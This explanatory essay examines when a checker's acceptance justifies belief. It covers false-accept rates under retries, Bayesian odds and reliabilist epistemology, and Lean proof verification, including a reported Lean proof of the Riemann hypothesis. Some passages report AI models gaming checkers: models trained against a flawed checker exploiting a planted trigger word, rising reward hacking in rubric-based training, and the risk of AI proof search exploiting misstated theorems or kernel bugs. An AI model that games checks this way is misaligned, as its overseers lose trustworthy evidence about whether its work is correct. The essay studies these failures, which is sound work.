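| 50 | 99.7% | 48.8% |

An answer accepted on a later attempt is less likely to be right, even though the checker is no less accurate on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. Most answerable questions drop out early with a right answer, so the questions left are increasingly unanswerable ones. An unanswerable question stays in until the checker wrongly accepts an answer, which it almost certainly will within 50 attempts. An answer accepted on the first attempt is right 86% of the time, one accepted on the third 37%, and one accepted on the fifth 5%.

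Iyengar derives an exact formula for this. For one question that the model gets right with probability q per attempt, let s = aq + b(1 − q) be the chance that the checker accepts an attempt. The chance of ending with a right answer within n attempts is

(aq/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

The first factor is the share of right answers among those that pass, which does not depend on the number of attempts, n. The second is the chance that at least one answer passes, which grows with n. Retrying therefore cannot make an accepted answer to a given question more likely to be right. When questions vary in difficulty, retrying also adds more and more accepted answers to the hard ones.

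This mixture is realistic. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older model, had an average success rate of 27% per attempt on a set of 128 problems. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had shown the effect two years earlier with short programming tasks. They checked programs with the small set of tests that came with each task, then used a much larger set to find out which accepted programs were right. Some weak models' accepted programs were right less often than a strong model's first attempts, so no number of retries could have made those models as accurate as the strong one. When a wrong program did four times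 as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they compared. With the same ratio, one attempt would be best in the worked example above, earning 0.12 points per question on average, while two attempts earn 0.02 and five lose 0.39. If b were zero, retrying would waste only time, which is why Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers from their argument.

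In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a model try each mathematics problem up to eight times, with a checker that compared only the final answer with a reference. Three mathematics PhDs then graded 100 accepted responses from each of three groups. They found faults in 28% of responses where two attempts had been enough to get an acceptance, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Many of the faults seem to be bad reasoning that ended in the right number, so the figures bear more on whether an accepted solution is valid than on whether its final answer is correct. Two language models that graded larger samples found faults at no more than about half the human graders' rate in any group, as one would expect if they shared some of the generator's blind spots.

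The worked example assumes that each wrong answer has an independent 10% chance of passing. At the other extreme, the model gives the same wrong answer to an unanswerable question every time, and the checker always gives the same verdict on it. Only 10% of the unanswerable questions would then ever yield an accepted answer, and about 88% of accepted answers would be right after 50 attempts. Real systems lie somewhere between these cases. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), which examines sets of attempts at one question during training, finds that a single checker's errors within a set are substantially dependent, though some of this dependence may only reflect how hard the question is. A reader therefore needs to know how many attempts the model made and, ideally, how varied they were.

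### When the generator has adapted to the checker

A false-accept rate is an average over the wrong answers that a particular model produced. Another model may make errors that are harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that model checkers catch fewer errors as the generator gets stronger, because weak generators often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes. Fixed tests have the same weakness. Iyengar compared 17 models on one set of programming tasks and found that the tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, the weakest model named, and 31% of those by GPT-4o.

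This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding of more errors among the accepted programs of weaker models, because the share of errors among accepted programs also depends on p. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests passed every right program, then by the odds rule 88% of the weak model's accepted programs would be right, compared with 97% of the strong one's.

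Training against the checker has a more drastic effect. Take the original example again, and suppose that the checker always gives the same verdict on the same output. Developers train the model until it produces only the kinds of answer that the checker accepted. Of these, 85.7% are right, so the model has improved a great deal. But the checker now accepts all the model's answers, including the wrong ones, so b has risen from 0.1 to 1 and an acceptance provides no new evidence. The 85.7% already reflects the checker's verdicts. Someone who kept using the old rates would multiply the odds by nine a second time and arrive at 98.2%, as if a second, independent checker had accepted the answer.

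Training against a fallible checker can make matters worse, because it rewards wrong answers that pass as much as right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of imperfect checkers in training. In one, researchers planted a flaw that made the checker accept any answer containing the word "python". The trained model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. When the flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

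Gupta and Joshi conclude that the outcome of training depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and repeat what triggers the error. For instance, with some programming tests that accepted wrong programs, training raised the model's scores without lowering its real accuracy, and wrong programs that passed did not become more common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports similarly varied results from three starting points. From the first, acceptance rose while correctness fell throughout the recorded training. From the second, correctness began to fall later, and from the third, both rose.

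How far b itself rises in ordinary training is less certain. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes close to measuring it. A weak model graded medical answers against lists of criteria, and a panel of stronger models served as the reference. At first, the panel judged that about 39% of the criteria newly credited by the weak grader were unmet, and this share had risen by about 25 points by the end of training. This is a share of new acceptances, not a false-accept rate, and the panel can also err. For checkers that compare answers with a known solution, Gupta and Joshi still call the rise a hypothesis. It is therefore sensible to measure b again on the trained model's wrong answers.

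Selection can have the same effect without any training. If a developer tries twenty models or prompts and keeps the one whose answers pass most often, it may have won partly because the checker missed some of its errors. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers carries a similar risk. Iyengar found that one scoring system, used this way, picked right answers to 86–93% of mathematics problems but only about 43% of the science questions. Accepting answers on a single judge's verdict had done better on those science questions.

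### When an acceptance is enough

When a check accepts an output, one is justified in believing it outright if the odds rule gives it a high enough probability and the numbers used in the rule are right for the case.

The rates should come from claims of the same kind and difficulty, made by the current version of the generator. Rates pooled over all of Iyengar's science questions imply that using nine judge calls instead of one would add 10 percentage points to the share of questions answered correctly at 64 attempts. The real gain was 4.8 points, because the judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question. Measuring a low rate also takes many examples. If a checker rejects all of 300 randomly chosen false claims, one can say with 95% confidence that b is below about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Showing that b is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such rejections, and somebody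 has to know by other means that the claims are false.

The report of the check should give the number of attempts, including failed ones and those made with other prompts or models. In the worked example, a reader who assumes one attempt when there were 50 would be 86% confident in each answer, although only 49% of the answers are right.

If the case rests on several checkers, their errors should be independent, or someone should have tested them all on the same false claims and counted how many of those claims every checker accepted. Even the second checker that repeated 60% of the first one's false acceptances raised the probability that the claim was true from 85.7% to 90%. Where a panel of models is likely to share errors, its agreement can be a reason to look further, and *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes checking such acceptances against evidence.

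Readers will seldom know b exactly, but for a single claim they can use its average over the possibilities they take seriously. Suppose someone is 95% sure that a checker works and has b = 0.001, and thinks there is a 5% chance that it is broken and accepts everything. The average b is about 0.051. Starting from p = 0.4, an acceptance then raises the probability to 92%, compared with 99.8% for a checker known to work. Running the same checker again would add almost nothing, because a broken one would accept the claim again.

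## Whether a reliable procedure is enough to justify belief

To use the odds rule, someone must know roughly how often a checker accepts true claims and how often it accepts false ones. Most people who rely on checkers have never seen these figures. If a checker happens to be very accurate, most of the beliefs they form from it will be true, but philosophers disagree about whether those beliefs are justified. Some think a reliable source is enough, while others think the believer must also have a reason to trust it.

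### Goldman's process reliabilism

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, made the best-known case for reliability. He first rejected several older proposals, including the idea that a belief is justified whenever it could not be false. His counterexample is Nelson, who believes a very complex mathematical truth because of confused reasoning. Nelson's belief could not be false, but it is unjustified because of how he arrived at it. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often produce false beliefs, whereas perception, memory and careful reasoning mostly produce true ones. Goldman concluded that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that causes it, a view called *process reliabilism*. A process is reliable to the extent that it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.

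Reliability and justification both come in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it in the far distance, because distant glimpses mislead people more often. Goldman sets no exact threshold, but he does not require perfect reliability. He also does not require believers to know that their beliefs are justified. If someone learned a fact from excellent evidence years ago and has since forgotten the evidence, Goldman still counts the belief as justified.

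Reasoning needs a slightly different test, since even perfect reasoning can lead from false premises to false conclusions. Goldman requires that reasoning give mostly true conclusions when its premises are true, and that the beliefs it starts from be justified. If someone concludes that an answer is probably right because a checker they believe is accurate accepted it, their conclusion is justified only if their belief in the checker's accuracy is justified too.

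Goldman, with some hesitation, counted only events in the believer's nervous system as part of the belief-forming process. But reading "accepted" on a screen is the same kind of neural event whether the checker is excellent or useless. To tell these cases apart, a reliabilist has to consider the checker too.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied Goldman's reliabilism to computer simulations. A simulation may involve more steps than anyone could examine, so if justification required surveying every step, nobody could be justified in believing the results. On Durán and Formanek's theory, *computational reliabilism*, a belief is justified if it results from a reliable simulation.

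They name four sources of reliability: verification and validation (testing whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements), robustness analysis (checking whether differently built models agree), the past successes and failures of similar methods, and expert knowledge. They consider expert knowledge weak on its own, and verification and validation stronger.

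Two simulations of an influenza epidemic illustrate robustness analysis. One represented individual people in Italy, and the other divided the population into regional groups. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the regional model had 5–10% more of the population infected. Their agreement supports the predicted timing, but it would be stronger support if the models had not shared their starting conditions.

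Durán and Formanek also demand more than Goldman does. They allow researchers to believe a reliable simulation's result without first justifying the method, but they require anyone who thinks a verification procedure is reliable to give reasons. Those reasons will depend on other methods, and Durán and Formanek leave open where this chain of justification ends.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. He sorts the signs of reliability, which he calls *reliability indicators*, into three groups. His main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for possible treatments. In 2020 a team led by Peter Richardson used it to look for existing drugs that might help against Covid-19, and found baricitinib, an arthritis drug.

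| Group of indicators | Examples | BenevolentAI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Validation against data, low error rates, success on new kinds of data | A search method with a good record on similar problems |
| Scientific practice | Expert knowledge, use of accepted concepts and theories | A network of known links between diseases, genes and drugs, built with help from physicians and chemists |
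| Social assessment | Debate, replication, further testing | Published criticism of the baricitinib proposal, the team's response and more laboratory tests |

Favalli and colleagues warned that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, such as herpes. Richardson's team largely accepted this concern for patients with weak immune systems.

These indicators give reasons to expect good results, but none of them shows how often the system's suggestions are right. After clinical trials, the US Food and Drug Administration approved baricitinib in 2022 for some adults in hospital with Covid-19. But a system that makes only one good suggestion in twenty could also have suggested it. Doctors now rely on the trials when they prescribe the drug, and the trials tested the drug, not the search system.

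Durán contrasts BenevolentAI with a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 photographs and reported a score of 0.954, which Durán reads as roughly 95% accuracy. He denies that this accuracy justifies believing that a particular person is a criminal, because the network has no connection with scientific knowledge about crime.

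A strict reliabilist cannot use that argument, since a process could be reliable without any such connection. A better argument uses the odds rule. Suppose that the network flags 95% of criminals and 5% of other people, and that 1% of the people it examines are criminals. Then only 16% of the people it flags are criminals, so believing that a person is a criminal because the network flagged them is a very unreliable process. Durán also doubts that the network would be as accurate on larger and more varied sets of photographs.

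### Reliable beliefs without reasons

In 1980 the American philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. Through this power, Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. BonJour denies that the belief is justified, because Norman himself has no reason to think it is true.

In a similar case from Keith Lehrer, a surgeon implants a thermometer and a tiny computer in Mr Truetemp's head without telling him. The devices give him accurate beliefs about the temperature, which he accepts without wondering where they come from. Lehrer argues that Mr Truetemp does not know the temperature.

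Goldman's 1979 paper already contains a possible answer. He adds the condition that a belief is unjustified if the person had another reliable process available that would have led them to give it up. If Norman had reflected, he would have noticed that he had no evidence of being clairvoyant, and he would presumably have dropped the belief. The same goes for Truetemp. This condition gives the verdict most people want, but it brings reasons back into the theory because it relies on Norman noticing that he has no reasons for his belief.

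Other reliabilists accept that Norman's belief is justified, odd as that seems. Their best argument concerns young children, who surely have justified beliefs about what is in front of them but cannot give a reason to trust their eyesight. This makes it hard to insist that a belief is justified only if the believer has a reason to trust its source. The argument is weaker for adults who use an unfamiliar program, since they know its answers come from a machine and can often look up how accurate it has been.

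### Which process counts

The process that produces a belief belongs to many kinds at once, and these can differ in reliability. Goldman noticed this difficulty in 1979, and in 1998 Earl Conee and Richard Feldman developed it into a general objection, the *generality problem*.

Suppose that a model answers 800 general questions, of which it gets 90% right, and 200 tax questions, of which it gets 50% right. A checker accepts 95% of the right answers of both kinds, 5% of the wrong general answers and 40% of the wrong tax answers. If someone believes an accepted answer to a tax question, each of these descriptions fits the process behind it:

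| Process | Resulting answers that are right |
|---|---|
| This model | 82% |
| This model on tax questions | 50% |
| This model followed by this checker | 94.7% |
| This model followed by this checker, on tax questions | 70.4% |

An even narrower description covers only this one answer, which makes the process either 100% or 0% reliable.

Goldman tentatively suggested counting only processes that can take beliefs with any content as input. He wanted to rule out believing whatever the Pope asserts, which would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible but would not, Goldman thought, justify anyone's beliefs. Applied strictly, his rule excludes all four descriptions in the table, since each involves believing what one particular model prints. This leaves something like "believing what computer programs print", which doesn't help anyone choose between programs.

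In 2004, James Beebe proposed a more useful rule, to keep narrowing the description as long as doing so changes the reliability. Following it changes the figure from 94.7% to 70.4%, and may lead to a separate figure for questions about pensions. If a program always gives the same answer to the same question, the narrowing stops only at the single question, where the figure is again 100% or 0%. In practice, people can stop at distinctions they recognise before knowing the right answer and for which they have enough past cases to measure a rate.

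The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* draws a related distinction between *global* reliability, across all or many uses of a process, and *local* reliability, in situations linked to the one at hand. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996 because a guidance software module that had worked on Ariane 4 was not locally reliable on the new rocket. The module tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit number, which can be no larger than 32,767, but Ariane 5's faster trajectory produced a larger value.

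Paul Humphreys takes such cases to show that a single grave error can be enough to stop treating a program as reliable, even if it hardly changes the error rate. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that this depends on what caused the error. If the error does not recur when someone runs the program again under similar conditions, it may have been bad luck, but if it does recur, some indicator of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. For example, the program NarxCare wrongly flagged a woman for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were in her name, a possibility nobody had considered when assessing the program. This is a sensible way to diagnose an error afterwards, but it gives less help beforehand, when people have to decide how far past success extends to a new use.

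### Evidentialism and the green label

Conee and Feldman defend *evidentialism*, the view that people are justified in believing something if the belief fits the evidence they have at the time. Norman and Truetemp pose no difficulty for this view, because neither has any evidence for his belief. Forgotten evidence is harder for evidentialists to handle. They must also distinguish a person who believes something because of good evidence from one who has the same evidence but believes it out of wishful thinking.

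Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, combines the two approaches. A language model can pass on information reliably, which gives its users one kind of justification. But Hila reserves knowledge for people who understand the grounds for a claim or, failing that, consistently assess how reliable their sources are. Hila fears that as models become more accurate, people will have less incentive to do either.

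To compare the theories, suppose Maya asks a program whether she can deduct the cost of a training course from her taxes. The answer is yes, and it is labelled "verified". She believes it without knowing what the label means. Perhaps the label appears only after a careful comparison with current tax law, and 99% of labelled answers are right. Or perhaps it appears whenever an answer contains a working link, and only 60% are right.

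By Goldman's basic theory, Maya is justified if the label stands for the careful comparison and unjustified if it stands for the link test, even though she can't tell which it stands for. This assumes that her process is "believing this program's labelled answers". If it is "believing anything with a green label", she may be unjustified either way. For an evidentialist, the quality of the hidden check makes no difference yet. Maya's evidence is a word, a colour and any experience she has had with such labels, which is probably too little to justify outright belief.

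Maya then reads an accurate account of what the label means and how often labelled answers have been right. If the label stands for the careful comparison, she is now justified on both theories. If it stands for the link test, she has an undercutting defeater, and if she keeps believing the answer because of the label, she is unjustified on both theories.

The theories can diverge again if the account Maya reads is false. Suppose the company made up a convincing record for the link test. She then has good evidence but an unreliable source, so evidentialists can call her belief justified while most reliabilists would not, though much depends on when she may take a company's word. Now suppose the check is excellent, but Maya reads a mistaken report in a respectable newspaper that it is a sham. Her source is still reliable, but Goldman's extra condition and evidentialism both imply that she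 should stop believing.

Alvin Plantinga holds that reliability is not enough for warrant, his term for whatever turns true belief into knowledge. A belief has warrant only if the believer's faculties are working properly in the kind of environment they were designed for, and the relevant part of their design aims at truth and is good at reaching it. One of his examples is a brain lesion that happens to make people believe they have a brain lesion. The process is reliable, but he argues that it doesn't give them knowledge.

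Plantinga was writing about people's own faculties, but his idea can also be applied to checkers. Suppose a bug makes Maya's label appear only on very short answers, 99% of which happen to be right. The label is reliable for now, but only by accident, and the next update could make it unreliable. Critics object that a creature formed by chance, with no design or evolutionary history, could still have justified beliefs about what it sees. That is a serious problem for a general theory of warrant, but Plantinga's condition is still useful for judging machines. If developers tuned a checker to keep users satisfied, its past accuracy is a weaker guide to its future accuracy.

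### Disagreements that affect practice

It matters little in practice whether Maya was justified before she knew what the label meant, because philosophers on both sides would advise her to find out. She can't find out by counting the checker's own acceptances as successes. The generality problem matters much more. In the worked example, a company could truthfully advertise that 94.7% of accepted answers are right, but a taxpayer should rely on the 70.4% figure.

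Another practical question is whether to test the machine alone or with its users. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that computational reliabilism must include the user, because a belief also depends on how someone interprets the output. Their example is a robot that helps police search for hazards such as dirty bombs. When its screen shows "door, 100%", a beginner may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Its radiation map is designed for solid sources, so an officer who doesn't know this could misread it in a contaminated laboratory. The reliability of the process can therefore depend on who reads the display.

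Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required reliability rises with the stakes. They use a well-known example in which someone remembers that their bank opens on Saturdays and decides to come back then. Many people would say that this person knows the bank will be open if a mistake would cost only a small fine, but needs to check if a mistake would be disastrous. Some philosophers reply that the stakes affect only what the person should do, not what they know or are justified in believing. Either way, the police need a more accurate radiation map than they would for a training exercise.

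Most users cannot assess such a system themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. The certifiers would need an account of the main design choices, the problems that the developers expected and what they did about them. Reliabilists therefore can't ignore a system's inner workings altogether. (Whether outsiders should also be able to contest the certificate is a question about authority.)

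Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, go further and assess the person and the AI system as a team. On their account, a patient is justified in accepting a diagnosis if the doctor and the system together form a reliable process, even if the system is not reliable alone. They describe Jack, a mathematics student whose language model often makes plausible mistakes. He makes it show alternative calculations, tries unusual cases and compares the results with his textbooks. Another student, Lloyd, has some reason to accept the answers that Jack and the model reach together, and would have a stronger reason if someone had tested the model thoroughly on mathematics.

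One sign of a reliable team is *complementarity*, which means that the team makes fewer errors than either member alone. Complementarity does not guarantee reliability, because a person who is wrong 40% of the time and a system that is wrong 50% of the time could form a team that is wrong 35% of the time. A team can also be reliable without it, since no team can do better than a system that never errs. Complementarity is also hard to achieve. Ferrario and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies, in which teams did worse on prediction tasks, on average, than their better member alone. An organisation that adds a human reviewer to an accurate checker should therefore test whether the reviewer improves the results.

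Reliability may also justify one claim without justifying another that people draw from the same system. Scientists often train a model to predict something, use an explanation method to find which features the model relies on, and conclude that those features matter in nature. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this does not follow even if the predictions are reliable, meaning that they match what happens, and the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes the model correctly. The model may still reach its predictions in a different way from how nature produces the outcomes.

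Their first example comes from a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues of neural networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. These helped because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The explanations correctly showed this reliance, but recognising that the markers were irrelevant to the disease required knowledge of X-rays and of the images' sources. The networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals.

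Further testing cannot expose a misleading feature that accompanies the disease wherever anyone tests. If hospitals always positioned sick patients differently from healthy ones, a network that detected the position would make the same predictions as one that detected disease in the lungs. To tell the two networks apart, someone would have to alter the images or find a ward that positions all patients alike, and both methods require some knowledge of the disease or of how hospitals take X-rays. Even two models that made perfect predictions for every possible patient could reach those predictions in different ways, and at most one of those ways might match what happens in the body.

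Oh and Jin accept that reliability can justify belief in the predictions themselves. A doctor may therefore be justified in believing the network's diagnosis in a hospital like those where it has done well. But the doctor would need other evidence to conclude that the features the network relies on are signs of the disease.

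## What a proof checker establishes

Retries, shared errors and training against a checker all do harm when the checker accepts false claims, so a checker that almost never does so avoids most of the harm. Formal proof checkers come closest to this, because they accept a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules. But they work only for claims that someone can state and prove in a formal language, and people can easily misunderstand what an accepted proof shows.

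The most popular proof assistant among mathematicians is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Most mathematicians who use Lean also use Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

### Proofs as terms

Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3 has the type ℕ, the natural numbers, and a function from natural numbers to natural numbers has the type ℕ → ℕ. A proposition is also a type, and its members are its proofs, so 2 + 2 = 4 has a member and 2 + 2 = 5 has none. Proving a proposition means writing a *term*, a formal expression, of that type.

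A proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof that some number has a certain property consists of a particular number and a proof that this number has the property. The rules for combining terms match the rules of logic. For example, if f has type P → Q and h has type P, then f applied to h has type Q. This rule is modus ponens in logic, and in programming it is the check that a function gets the right kind of input.

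The claim that 2^67 − 1 is composite can take this form in Lean:

∃ a b : ℕ, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 2^67 - 1

In words, there are natural numbers a and b, both greater than 1, whose product is 2^67 − 1. The proof term consists of Cole's factors from 1903 and short proofs of the three conditions. Lean's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects proofs, goes through the term piece by piece. It checks that each factor is greater than 1, multiplies the two, calculates 2^67 − 1 and compares the results. If they differ, the kernel rejects the term.

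People usually use *tactics*, commands that search for a suitable term, or ask a language model to write the code, rather than write whole terms by hand. Tactics can be arbitrarily complicated because the kernel rejects any faulty term they produce.

### Who and what one has to trust

The verdict of Lean's kernel depends on the proof term, so the author's reliability, reputation, confidence and methods make no difference to it, and neither does the number of attempts. If Lean's rules lead only from truths to truths, a false statement has no proof, and a model that tries fifty million times will not find one. The model might, however, find a flaw elsewhere, such as a badly worded statement or a bug in the kernel.

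The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to trick the user or the software. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. So far this is only a precaution. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

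People who rely on an accepted proof don't have to trust its author, but they do have to trust the *trusted base*. This is everything that must work correctly for the acceptance to mean what people take it to mean.

| Part of the trusted base | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Formal statement and its definitions | They express a different claim from the one people have in mind |
| Axioms and rules of the logic | They contradict each other, so that every statement has a proof |
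| Kernel | A programming mistake lets an invalid term through |
| Compiler, other supporting software and hardware | The kernel's code is right, but the computer runs it wrongly |
| Programs that read the proof and display the statement | The kernel checks one formula and people see another |

Most proofs in Mathlib use at most three axioms. One makes equivalent propositions equal, another lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, and the third lets them choose an element from any non-empty collection. Hales cites 1997 work by Benjamin Werner that translates set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and translates a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra assumptions about very large sets. Mathematicians who already rely on set theory therefore take on little extra risk by trusting Lean's logic.

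The kernel is a bigger worry because a bug in July 2026 let it accept a false disproof of a famous conjecture (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Even a perfect kernel needs other software to run. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) mentions the compiler and the library for arithmetic on large numbers, which the kernel would need to multiply Cole's factors.

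### What theorem is it?

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) imagines being given computer files and told that they contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He divides the problem of whether to believe this into two questions: "Is it a theorem?" and "What theorem is it?"

A machine can answer the first question, which is only whether the files contain a valid proof in the given formal system. Anyone who distrusts the machine can run a different checker, preferably one simple enough to read and understand. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had argued in 1979 that people could only believe a machine-checked proof blindly or not at all. Pollack replied that confidence in such a proof could grow gradually, as it does for ordinary proofs, because many people can check it independently.

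No machine can settle the second question, because answering it means comparing a formal statement with an informal idea. Somebody has to read the statement, the definitions it depends on directly or indirectly, and any unproved assumptions. They don't have to read the lemmas (intermediate results) or any definition that appears only in the proof.

Suppose someone defines "IsPrime n" to mean True, a proposition that always holds, and then proves IsPrime (2^67 − 1). The kernel correctly accepts the proof, since the formal statement holds under that definition, but Mersenne's claim that 2^67 − 1 is prime is still false. Other checkers would accept the proof too, but a person could find the error by reading the one-line definition.

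### Buzzard's four questions

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. The following month, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, listed four questions people should ask before calling such results correct. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, which is also what Pollack meant by "What theorem is it?" The second is whether the code compiles. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes the other two, "does the code prove the theorem as stated?" and "does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?"

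**Does the statement match?** Buzzard's example of a mismatch looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

A Lean statement that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in the natural numbers when n is at least 3 appears to express Fermat's Last Theorem. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though no proof of it will compile. A program could easily prove its negation, and a careless reader might then announce that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Adding the condition that a, b and c are positive corrects the statement.

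Experts make such mistakes too. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes an early version of Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean functions need a value everywhere, so proof assistants fill such gaps with "junk values", for example by setting 1/0 to 0. The early version did not exclude the number 1, where the junk value followed from earlier conventions and nobody had chosen it. If that value had been 0, the formal statement would have been trivially false. Loeffler and Stoll worked out that it is ½(γ − log 4π), where γ is a constant of about 0.577. This is about −0.98, so the early version was right by luck. They warn that an AI system searching for proofs could exploit a mistake like this, leading mathematicians to believe that it had settled a conjecture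 when it had settled something much easier.

Buzzard counts 290 results in OpenAI's release that come with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. In one paper, OpenAI claims a fully general proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who sees "with Lean code" next to this result may think that the check covered the conjecture.

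Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement fits on a few lines, but it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. His reasoning holds if a wrong definition had dropped a group from the list, because the theorem would then be false and the system could not have proved it. But if a definition let in groups that don't belong on the list, the theorem might be easier to prove.

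Checking that a formal proof compiles can require a very large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he first put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because unknown code might delete files. His computer then ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for anything until he saw the code compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

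Code can compile without proving the statement it appears to prove. A file could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, and the kernel would accept this because the conclusion follows from the axiom. A file could also contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or its own definition of a familiar term, like the false IsPrime.

The tool Comparator looks for these tricks. A person first writes a short "challenge" file that states the theorem without proving it. According to the instructions on Ecosyste.ms, Comparator builds this file and the submitted proof separately, each in a sandbox, and checks that everything used in the statement is the same in both. It then checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and runs the proof through the kernel. The example settings on Reservoir, Lean's package index, permit only the three standard axioms.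 People still have to read the challenge file, but it is usually much shorter than the proof.

A proof may pass because its code exploits a bug in the checker. The usual safeguard is to export the proof and run it through other kernels written by different programmers, since an exploit that works on one kernel is less likely to work on all of them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. For a complex number s with real part above 1, the zeta function ζ(s) is the sum of 1/n^s over all positive whole numbers n. Mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1, and the extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis states that all its other zeros have real part ½. If so, this tightly limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from the expected number.

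The Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files and a four-page note, with no full written exposition. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code has no comments, that Alpöge admitted he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and that he chose not to publish a prose draft of more than 250,000 pages.

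Nobody could have read the proof by the next day, 21 November, but that day the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" in it and certified that both the statement and the proof were correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The certificate goes through Buzzard's questions in order.

The statement comes from Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it before the proof existed. In Lean's notation, slightly simplified, it is

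∀ s : ℂ, ζ(s) = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = −2(n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → Re(s) = ½.

If s is a zero of the zeta function and is not 1 or any of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then its real part is ½. The condition s ≠ 1 removes the junk value, and n + 1 appears because n can be 0. Someone who doubts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can test the result another way. Maier reports that volunteers combined the new proof with an older formal proof to derive Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis but concerns only the sums of the divisors of whole numbers. A wrong definition of the zeta function would probably have broken that derivation.

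Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official versions and found them identical byte for byte. The comparison matters because an altered copy of Mathlib could have contained a different zeta function under the same name.

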